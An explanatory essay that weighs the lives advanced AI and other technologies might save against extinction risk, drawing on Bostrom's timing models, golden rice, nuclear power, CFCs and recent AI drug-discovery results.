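# Weighing technologies that could save billions of lives against the existential risk they carry

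## What is being weighed against what?

Many informed people expect advanced artificial intelligence to save or lengthen billions of lives, and some of these people also think it could end humanity. Other technologies may pose the same kind of choice. In the simplest case, a technology may prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, but it may also kill everyone. If nobody uses it, people will go on dying of the things it might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this situation to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation.

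The benefit heuristic is the rule of thumb that a technology deserves serious positive weight if many informed people expect it to save very many lives, so delaying it needs a justification. (This is not an established term.) Whether the rule is good depends partly on which benefits and harms are weighed against each other, and in what units.

### The present death toll

Bostrom estimates that going without the technology means 170,000 deaths a day. That agrees with the United Nations projections of 2024, which Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025) lists by year. They give 62.4 million deaths for 2024, or about 171,000 a day, and 63.6 million for 2026, or 174,000 a day. The world had around 8.2 billion people in 2025, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023). *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute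 INED, gives a population of about 8.3 billion for 2026 and a life expectancy of 73.8 years. Annual deaths will rise as populations grow and age, reaching 73.7 million in 2035 and 91.9 million in 2050 in the UN projections.

These deaths are from every cause, including car crashes and wars, so no medical technology could prevent all of them, though most people who die today die of ageing or illness. People are also dying at older ages. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. At those ages, the years gained by saving a life depend on how it is saved, and a count of deaths does not measure them. An 85-year-old cured of pneumonia may die of heart failure three years later, whereas reversing her ageing may give her decades or much longer.

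### The danger

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology could do; a technological maturity that is bad and cannot be fixed; and ruin after a good start. Because the list includes permanent stagnation, a permanent ban on advanced technology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Extinction clearly qualifies, but the term's boundaries are unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value.

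Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs already far exceed every human player, but only at chess. Bostrom leaves both superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) undefined because his argument does not depend on their exact definitions.

Launch risk, often called p(doom), is the probability that deploying superintelligence kills everyone. According to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom has also called this kind of danger "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord has called it "transition risk". The danger comes all at once, as in a parachute jump, rather than building up over years, as with smoking. A real launch might be gradual, with no single decisive moment, but Bostrom models it as one event to keep the structure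 clear.

The probability of disaster can only express how strongly someone ought to believe in it on present evidence, because there is no record of past launches from which to work out a frequency. Bostrom's 2013 article gives the example of a cave that may or may not house a hungry lion. For anyone who cannot tell, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in, even if it is in fact empty.

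### The measuring rods

Expected value is the average result of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, although it never pays £5. A launch with a 5% risk of killing everyone in a world of 8.3 billion carries 415 million expected deaths, although it would kill either everyone or no one. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe expected value as the standard measure in orthodox decision theory. Anyone who thinks all-or-nothing gambles need different treatment will object to this step in many of the calculations.

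The mortality hazard is the chance per year of dying, among those still alive. If the hazard never changes, expected remaining life is one divided by the hazard. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of around 0.07% a year, which gives 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom uses this figure for life expectancy after a successful launch because he assumes that people will stop ageing but still die from accidents and other such causes at the rate young people do today.

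The formula can mislead when applied to real populations, because the risk of death rises steeply with age and much of the world is young. The world's death rate is about 0.77% a year, and one divided by that gives an unrealistic remaining life expectancy of 130 years. Bostrom starts instead from average remaining life, which he rounds to 40 years (a life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of just over 30). As a constant hazard, that is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, more than three times the current death rate. A model built on it therefore overstates deaths in the first years of any delay.

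A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts the same. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, uses this measure. In an example from York Health Economics Consortium's *Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY)* (2016), someone lives ten years in a state of health worth 0.8 and then five in a state worth 0.5, for a total of 10.5 QALYs. A drug that ended chronic pain without lengthening anyone's life would save no lives or life-years but could still yield many QALYs.

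The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less. Someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £103 next year discounts at 3%, the rate Bostrom treats as "medium". This rate reflects only impatience, because his models account for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives separately, through the hazard. At 3%, an endless life is worth only about 33 present years, while 40 more years of life are worth about 23. Discounting at this rate therefore reduces the value of 1,400 more years from 35 times that of 40 years to less than one and a half times.

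### Whose lives count

On the person-affecting view, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count. Suppose a couple could have a third child but decide not to. On the person-affecting view, nobody has missed out. On the impersonal view, the absence of a life that would probably have been good is a loss, though other things may outweigh it.

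The views differ sharply on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Bostrom's 2013 article, between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the second would kill another 83 million. If only existing people matter, the first war does nearly all the harm of the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing.

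Bostrom estimates how many people those generations could include. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, that makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of a hundred years each. Greaves and Tarsney call this a typical lower-end estimate. It leaves out settlement of other planets and minds that run on computers.

Bostrom has written from both standpoints. His 2013 article sets out what follows from the impersonal one, while his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. The later paper does not retract the earlier view. In the discussion under its forum version, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

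### One gamble, four counts

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose the launch risk is 5% today and ten more years of safety work would reduce it to zero, a generous assumption in favour of waiting. The UN projects a total of 685 million deaths from 2026 to 2035; suppose the technology would prevent 600 million of them, all among people alive now. The table gives the expected loss under each option relative to a successful launch today.

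| What one counts | Loss if we go now | Loss if we wait ten years | Better option | Going is better below a launch risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today | 415 million | 600 million | Go | 7% |
| Their life-years, if the technology adds 10 years to an average of 40 | 21 billion | 6 billion | Wait | 1.4% |
| Their life-years, if it stops ageing (1,400 years each) | 580 billion | 840 billion | Go | 7% |
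| Possible future lives (10^16) | 500 trillion | 600 million | Wait | 0.000006% |

The danger is the same in every row. If we count lives, an 85-year-old who dies during the wait counts as much as a child who dies in the catastrophe, and waiting looks worse than launching. If we count years of life and the technology is an ordinary medical advance, those who die waiting lose ten years each, while a failed launch takes fifty from the average person, so waiting is better. If the technology stops ageing altogether, the 85-year-old has as much to lose as the child, and launching is better again. In the last row, the present generation hardly matters. A utilitarian argument in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* goes further, treating a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk as more important than avoiding a delay of ten million years.

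All four answers would stay the same if ten years of work only halved the launch risk, to 2.5%. They are more sensitive to the risk today. If that risk is 10%, waiting is better on every count, and if it is 1%, launching now is better on every count except future lives. So for those who care only about people alive now, the choice of unit matters most within a fairly narrow range of risk, though quite a few people's estimates might fall in that range. For those who count future lives, hardly any realistic launch risk would favour launching now, provided that waiting really does lower the risk.

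In the person-affecting rows, it is unclear whether the people who "will exist anyway" include the roughly 1.3 billion children who will be born during the ten years if the world waits. They will exist if the launch is put off or goes well, but most of them never will if it kills everyone today. Including them would add some 67 million to the expected loss of lives from launching now. That is too little to change the answer in the first row, but it could change the answer with other numbers.

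### Whether, when and in which form

In the table, "go" means today and "wait" means ten years. People have to decide whether to build a dangerous technology, when to build it, and in which form. These questions can have different answers, but public argument about AI tends to reduce them to a cruder choice between building it and banning it. Similarly, someone who wants to get to the far side of a frozen lake can ask whether the trip is worth making, how long to let the ice thicken, and whether to take the road round the shore instead.

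Confusing the first two can make a calculation wrong by a factor of more than ten. Suppose again that the technology stops ageing. If the only alternative is never to launch, then in Bostrom's simplest model a person with 40 years left gains life expectancy from launching at any risk below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If the alternative is a safe launch ten years from now, the limit in the table is 7%. Both calculations are correct, but the 97% limit is not an argument against a delay, and a good case for a delay does not justify giving the technology up.

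People can easily mistake a call to delay a technology for a call never to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI under a treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that they nonetheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he reads them correctly, he and they disagree about when to build it, though by an enormous margin.

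The form a technology takes gets less attention than it should. "AI" covers both a program that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein and a system that could run a laboratory, a company or an army without human help. Both might contribute to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are not equally dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that a breakthrough against ageing could come from AI short of AGI, from specialised uses of AGI that stop short of full deployment, or from medical research without AI, though he thinks this is more likely if AGI is still decades away. The benefit heuristic is a rule about delay, so it mainly concerns timing. Applying it still requires specifying which form of the technology would save the lives, because lives that a safer form would save just as soon are no reason to hurry the dangerous one.

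## Why favour a technology that many believe could save billions of lives?

The benefit heuristic applies when many people who know the relevant science expect a technology to save very many lives and can explain roughly how. Enthusiasm among investors or the public is not enough. The heuristic counts only the technology's incremental benefit, which is the lives that safer methods would not save.

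Under the rule, anyone who proposes a delay has to say what the delay would achieve. The rule sets no fixed weight, because the right weight depends on how many lives are at stake and how likely the technology is to save them. Suppose informed people give a new vaccine a 60% chance of saving a million lives a year. Each year of delay would mean 600,000 more expected deaths. If a six-month trial has a 10% chance of catching a defect that would kill five million people, it would prevent 500,000 expected deaths while the delay would cause 300,000, so the trial is worthwhile. If the chance is only 1%, the trial would prevent 50,000 expected deaths, and the vaccine should go ahead without it.

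The heuristic is therefore a presumption, like the presumption of innocence, and good enough evidence can defeat it. Evidence might show that the benefit is small, that a safer substitute will arrive soon, or that a delay would prevent more harm than it causes. A right not to have the risk imposed could also defeat the presumption, however the benefits and harms compare.

Some people think this presumption rules out caution. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* argues that ending work towards superintelligence could quickly lead to more than a billion deaths. It concedes that AI "could end us all one day", but favours taking the benefits now and dealing with the consequences if and when they arise. It never estimates how likely the catastrophe is, and its argument would lead to the same conclusion whether launching a superintelligence carried a 1% or a 90% risk of catastrophe.

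Caution can also block a technology. Golden rice is genetically modified to help prevent vitamin A deficiency, and in 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for planting. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, the judges cited conflicting scientific views and barred commercial planting until government agencies proved the rice safe. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already evaluated its food safety favourably. The judges upheld the ban later that year, relying on a lack of "full scientific certainty", according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. No crop, including ordinary rice, could meet that standard. The developer appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according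 to Manila Bulletin (2025).

### Deaths nobody notices

If a new drug kills a patient, the family may find out and sue, but most people who die because a good drug arrived five years late never learn that it could have saved them. Two biases may make deaths from delay even easier to ignore. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over lesser harm caused by action. Status quo bias is a mistaken preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

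*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews the evidence for status quo bias. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service. It would be odd if the two groups just happened to have opposite tastes. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that any single study like this could have other explanations, but they think the evidence as a whole suggests that the bias is widespread.

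The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising average human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even by a medically safe method, can be asked whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few values of any quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. The objector then has to explain the coincidence, and if they cannot, status quo bias is a likely source of the objection.

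Some people who object to a change can explain why the status quo is better. Evolution has probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body. The United States might lose more by switching to metric units than it would gain, even if metric units are better. Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with losses from switching. Suppose a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to stop this. But letting the poison disappear has the same result as using the therapy in a world that never had the poison, which suggests that the therapy would have been good there too.

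The test also applies to lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about much longer lives but said it would not wish for shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to give an argument for why the present maximum is about right.

The reversal test has less force against people who want to delay a dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, and superintelligence would be an enormous change. Applied to the speed of AI development, the test challenges only people who oppose both speeding up and slowing down. It doesn't challenge people who want a ban, because they think the current speed is much too high. The test also doesn't show that killing is no worse than letting die, since Bostrom and Ord mostly set aside moral constraints of that kind. It does support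 counting the people who die during a delay, even though nobody can name them.

### How much is informed belief worth?

If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat the same report instead, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Likewise, when the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their numerical forecasts is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

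A list of eminent supporters is weaker evidence than it seems when they rely on the same research. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter attacking Greenpeace's campaign against golden rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) cited the letter in *Golden Rice* to support their claim that bad regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years. Few laureates work on rice breeding or childhood nutrition, so most of the signatories presumably relied on the same published research, and their signatures add little to it.

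Commercial interest is another reason to discount optimistic claims. A company that sells AI gains when investors believe AI will cure cancer. The discount should not be total, because people inside a company may know things outsiders do not, and opponents can have interests too. Some critics have claimed, for example, that campaigns against modified crops help environmental groups raise money. Opinions that go against someone's interests or earlier commitments are better evidence. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) recounts that Glenn Stone, an anthropologist at Washington University in St Louis, had argued that golden rice deserved a chance to succeed. His later doubts are therefore harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

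Even disinterested experts can be right that a technology will work and wrong about when it will arrive. Around 2000, experienced rice breeders expected the first commercial varieties of golden rice by 2002. They were right that the grain could be made to produce beta-carotene, but the first approval for planting came in 2021. Something similar may happen with medical AI. A specialist in using AI to find promising molecules may know little about whether those molecules will cure anyone or when most patients will get them. Informed belief in a benefit is reason enough to take it seriously, but forecasts of its size or date deserve much less confidence.

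### Speculative arguments against tangible goods

A rule of thumb can also protect people from being argued out of large, tangible benefits. An argument with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 35% chance of being right at every step. People tend to judge such arguments by whether each step sounds plausible, so they overrate the conclusion. They may also have missed a step, or an effect that works in the other direction.

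Greenpeace claimed in 2012 that golden rice, if introduced on a large scale, could worsen malnutrition and eventually undermine food security. For that to happen, families would presumably have to eat a less varied diet because of the rice, health programmes would have to fail to correct this, and the harm would have to exceed the benefit of the added vitamin A. Each step is possible, but without evidence, these possibilities are a poor reason to withhold a food that might prevent blindness.

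But arguments for a technology can have just as many steps. The claim that superintelligence will end ageing, for example, depends on many steps, some of which nobody has tested. And some long arguments for caution turn out to be right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone, letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. At the time this was a speculative case against useful products, but other scientists checked the steps and confirmed them. An argument with many steps needs checking, and people who have checked it should judge it by what they found.

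### What waiting has cost

Golden rice is the usual example of a harmful delay. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Researchers inserted two genes that make the grain produce it, and had a prototype by 1999. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of going blind.

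*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated how many years of healthy life India lost to a ten-year delay in growing golden rice. It started from an earlier assessment that put India's burden from vitamin A deficiency at about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years annually, each equal to a year of healthy life lost to early death or to an equivalent amount of disability. Under that assessment's pessimistic assumptions, golden rice would save about 204,000 of these a year, less than a tenth of the burden. Assuming that farmers could have started growing it in 2002, the loss by 2012 came to 2.04 million life-years, or 1.42 million with future years discounted at 3%.

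They also calculated how serious a feared harm would have to be to justify waiting. Introducing the rice at once was worth $2.76 billion to India before allowing for the feared harm. Waiting was worth $1.07 billion, assuming the regulator would learn the truth after ten years on average and had a 50% chance of finding the fears groundless. Waiting therefore made sense only if the feared harm exceeded the difference, about $1.7 billion. This comes close to quantifying the benefit heuristic. However, the model counts all of the feared harm against immediate introduction, even though it gives the harm only a 50% chance of being real. Counting half of it would double the threshold to $3.4 billion. Neither threshold is evidence of how much harm regulators actually feared.

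The main dispute is about the 2002 starting date. In WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, Stone says that the rice had not succeeded in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was based, and that nobody had yet submitted it for approval there. Activists destroyed one plot in 2013, but he doubts that this mattered much. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, breeders had crossed one version into local varieties when they might have tried many at once. Even lenient regulation could have saved few of the life-years in the estimate if Stone is right about the cause, but if Wesseler and Zilberman are right, regulation was partly responsible for the failures in the test plots.

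Olvera's newer estimate, in *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard*, has the same weakness. She attributes about 106,000 children's deaths in eleven countries to the delay, assuming that the current variety was ready by 2005, that planting would have begun between 2006 and 2013 depending on the country, and that adoption would have levelled off at 70%. India accounts for around three-quarters of the deaths that full adoption would prevent each year, so the total depends heavily on what would have happened there. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) blames the whole toll on Greenpeace and its allies, without accounting for the breeding problems Stone described.

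The evidence for nuclear power is stronger. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many people would have died from air pollution if the electricity from reactors had come from fossil fuels instead. Their central estimate was 1.84 million. They used data for 1971 to 2009 and compared this figure with about 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013). Their upper estimate was over 7.5 million, as the industry outlet World Nuclear News reported in *Life-saving case for nuclear*.

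Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues accused Kharecha and Hansen of picking the worst estimates of deaths from coal, which the pair denied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013). Fossil fuels also might not have replaced every reactor. Still, if the true number of deaths prevented were only a tenth of Kharecha and Hansen's central estimate, nuclear power would have prevented almost forty times as many deaths as it caused. This comparison leaves out any contribution that civilian reactors made to the spread of nuclear weapons.

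Vaccines have the best record. Andrew Shattock and colleagues modelled what would have happened without vaccination against 14 diseases, and estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that it had averted 154 million deaths since 1974. Like the nuclear figure, this is the benefit of having the technology at all, and a short delay would have reduced that benefit by only a small part.

### Where early confidence was misplaced

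In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors such as Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would harm the public. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use worldwide would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

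Leaded petrol shows that expert reassurance can be wrong, but it is hardly evidence against the benefit heuristic. Its expected benefit was better engines rather than saved lives, and lead added little because ethanol could also stop knocking. CFCs are a harder case for the heuristic. They replaced poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and refrigeration keeps food and vaccines from spoiling. Someone applying the heuristic in 1930 would probably have favoured CFCs, and would have had no particular reason to worry about the upper atmosphere.

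The world had time to correct both mistakes. Countries phased out leaded petrol one by one, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Having enough time was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. If industry had developed similar compounds based on bromine, he thought, the hole could have covered the whole world year-round by the 1970s, before anyone could explain it.

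### When the worst outcome is not survivable

Vaccines, reactors and modified crops have a good record partly because people could survive their failures. A bad batch of vaccine can kill many people, but doctors notice and withdraw it. Nobody can learn this way from a technology that kills everyone. Suppose humanity had adopted 20 technologies, each with a 5% risk of causing extinction. It would have had a 36% chance of surviving them all. If it did survive, historians would find 20 successes and no extinctions, just as they would if the technologies had been perfectly safe. A long run of successes is therefore poor evidence that the next technology cannot cause extinction. Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. In 1983, for example, the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack.

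In 2014 Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors proposed a version of the precautionary principle for actions that might cause ruin, meaning worldwide and irreversible harm. They want proponents of such an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, though for most risks they accept ordinary weighing of harms against benefits. Judging a risk by its average outcome makes sense for someone who can recover from losses, but nobody recovers from ruin, and small risks of it add up. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. Taleb and his co-authors did not apply the principle to nuclear power as such, because they thought damage from an accident would stay fairly local. They did apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and might disrupt ecosystems everywhere, so on their view the caution about golden rice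 was justified.

Opponents object that the precautionary principle can forbid both an action and its opposite. Wesseler and Zilberman discuss a comparison with Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to worship God. But a jealous rival god might punish that worship, so the same reasoning also gives a reason not to worship. Similarly, a new crop might conceivably destroy ecosystems, while rejecting it might conceivably lead to famine and nuclear war. Taleb's version of the principle is less vulnerable to this objection because it covers only harms that could spread worldwide, but it still needs a way to tell serious possibilities from fanciful ones.

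Another objection to banning a dangerous technology is that a ban can leave other dangers in place. Bostrom and Ord argue that greater intelligence might create new risks but could also help people to prevent pandemics and threats that nobody has yet understood, so both effects have to count. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, and a new technology would cut this to 0.01% but carries a one-off 5% risk of killing everyone. Over 50 years, the total risk is 4.9% without the technology and 5.5% with it, but over a century it is 9.5% without it and 5.9% with it. A rule against taking any risk of extinction would then make extinction more likely in the long run, unless people could use the time to make the technology safer.

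## How many lives could advanced AI save, and how many depend on its most dangerous forms?

Applying the benefit heuristic to AI requires an estimate of how many lives AI would save. The best-known optimistic forecast is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which he predicts that AI could achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

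Dario Amodei's forecast period begins when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Once it exists, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and to prevent Alzheimer's. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He says these predictions have no rigorous method behind them and will almost certainly be wrong in their details.

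### Why biology might speed up

Amodei's main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits them, because the same few people make them repeatedly and could often have made them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He guesses that millions of brilliant researchers would make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts that they would make them 100 times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

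The evidence has other explanations. The same people may keep making discoveries because success brings them money, equipment and the best students. CRISPR may look overdue only in hindsight. Biologists worked out what it does in bacteria partly by matching pieces of it to the DNA of viruses, and they could not do that until others had sequenced enough viruses.

The prediction about lifespan is the weakest. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so doubling it again would be "on trend". But he acknowledges that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Curing the diseases of old age adds far fewer years to each life than preventing a child's death does. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself, and no treatment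 has been shown to do that in people.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is wrong about diminishing returns, the cures might come sooner, but people would also have less time to notice and correct anything dangerous.

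### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo. The result is promising, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

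Other results are mixed. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported success in two phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a pill designed with physics simulations and machine learning, but it treats psoriasis, which is rarely fatal. In 2025 Recursion, a company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm encouraging early results.

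In *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted clinical trials of molecules discovered with AI. Of the 24 molecules that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four of ten had succeeded, which is about normal. So AI may have become good at designing safe molecules without becoming much better at predicting which ones will work. With a sample this small, though, the true phase 2 rate could easily be much higher or lower.

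A trade association's figures for 2011 to 2020 show that about 52% of drugs across the industry passed phase 1. Of the drugs that reached each later stage, 29% passed phase 2, 58% passed phase 3 and 91% won approval. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 8%. Raising the phase 1 rate alone to 21 in 24 (88%) would lift the overall rate to about 13%, a real improvement but far less than a tenfold one.

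AI has also designed viruses that attack bacteria. TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) describes how the company Radical Numerics used an AI model to rewrite the part of a virus that attaches to its target. Of the variants with 11 to 15 changes, 69.9% worked as viruses, compared with 4.8% of variants with random changes. Doctors gave some of the viruses to a patient whose infection had resisted antibiotics and every existing virus available to treat it, but the company has not disclosed what happened to the patient. Antibiotic resistance was associated with about 4.7 million deaths in 2021.

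### A disputed discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a finding that looked more like the discoveries Amodei had in mind. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding it with "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

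Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken the work. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

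The dispute matters here because it affects how much AI added. If Mestre, a doctoral student, had already found the system, then at best Anthropic's agents would have brought the discovery forward by however long he needed to publish it. Mestre had also used Claude extensively, so his research did not happen without AI either. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues showed in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection, but not that the system can edit genes.

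A second result, in November, concerned vaults, which are hollow particles of unknown purpose found by the thousand in human cells. Claude searched 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found candidates in bacteria and their viruses, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Seven of the candidates formed vault-like particles in the laboratory. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

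The Russian report *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) says that, according to Anthropic, purifying vaults took 90 minutes instead of three days, and building a model of their structure took 34 hours instead of several weeks. These large savings support Amodei's view that AI can speed up laboratory work as well as data analysis, though some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments. Mice without the main vault protein also seem healthy, so the finding may never lead to a treatment.

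### From discovery to lives saved

CRISPR, a repeating pattern in DNA, took 36 years to lead to an approved treatment. Japanese researchers first noticed the repeats in 1987. Scientists turned them into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and Britain approved the first treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders, in 2023. The treatment costs about $2 million per patient in the United States, and most people with sickle cell disease, one of the two disorders, live in Africa. If an AI had noticed the repeats a year sooner, the treatment might have arrived a year sooner, or much less than that if something else was delaying the work.

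The table gives rough times for each stage of developing an ordinary drug and says where more intelligence would help.

| Step | Usual time | What more intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | Years, sometimes decades | A lot where good data exist, much less where nobody has done the experiments |
| Designing a drug and testing it in animals | 3–6 years | Most of the design work, but not the time animals take to respond |
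| Trials in people | 6–7 years | Planning and recruitment, and the number of patients if the drug works very well |
| Approval | 6–12 months | Preparing and checking the evidence |
| Manufacture | Months to several years | Designing the process, and to a lesser extent building the factory |
| Delivery to poor countries | Often 10–20 years | Logistics, and the design of treatments that are easier to deliver |

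Amodei has a good reply to the worry that clinical trials will delay new treatments. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Suppose 20% of patients die on the existing treatment. If a new drug lowers this to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If it lowers deaths to 10%, they need only about 200 in each group. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works, as they did with the Covid vaccines, which took about nine months.

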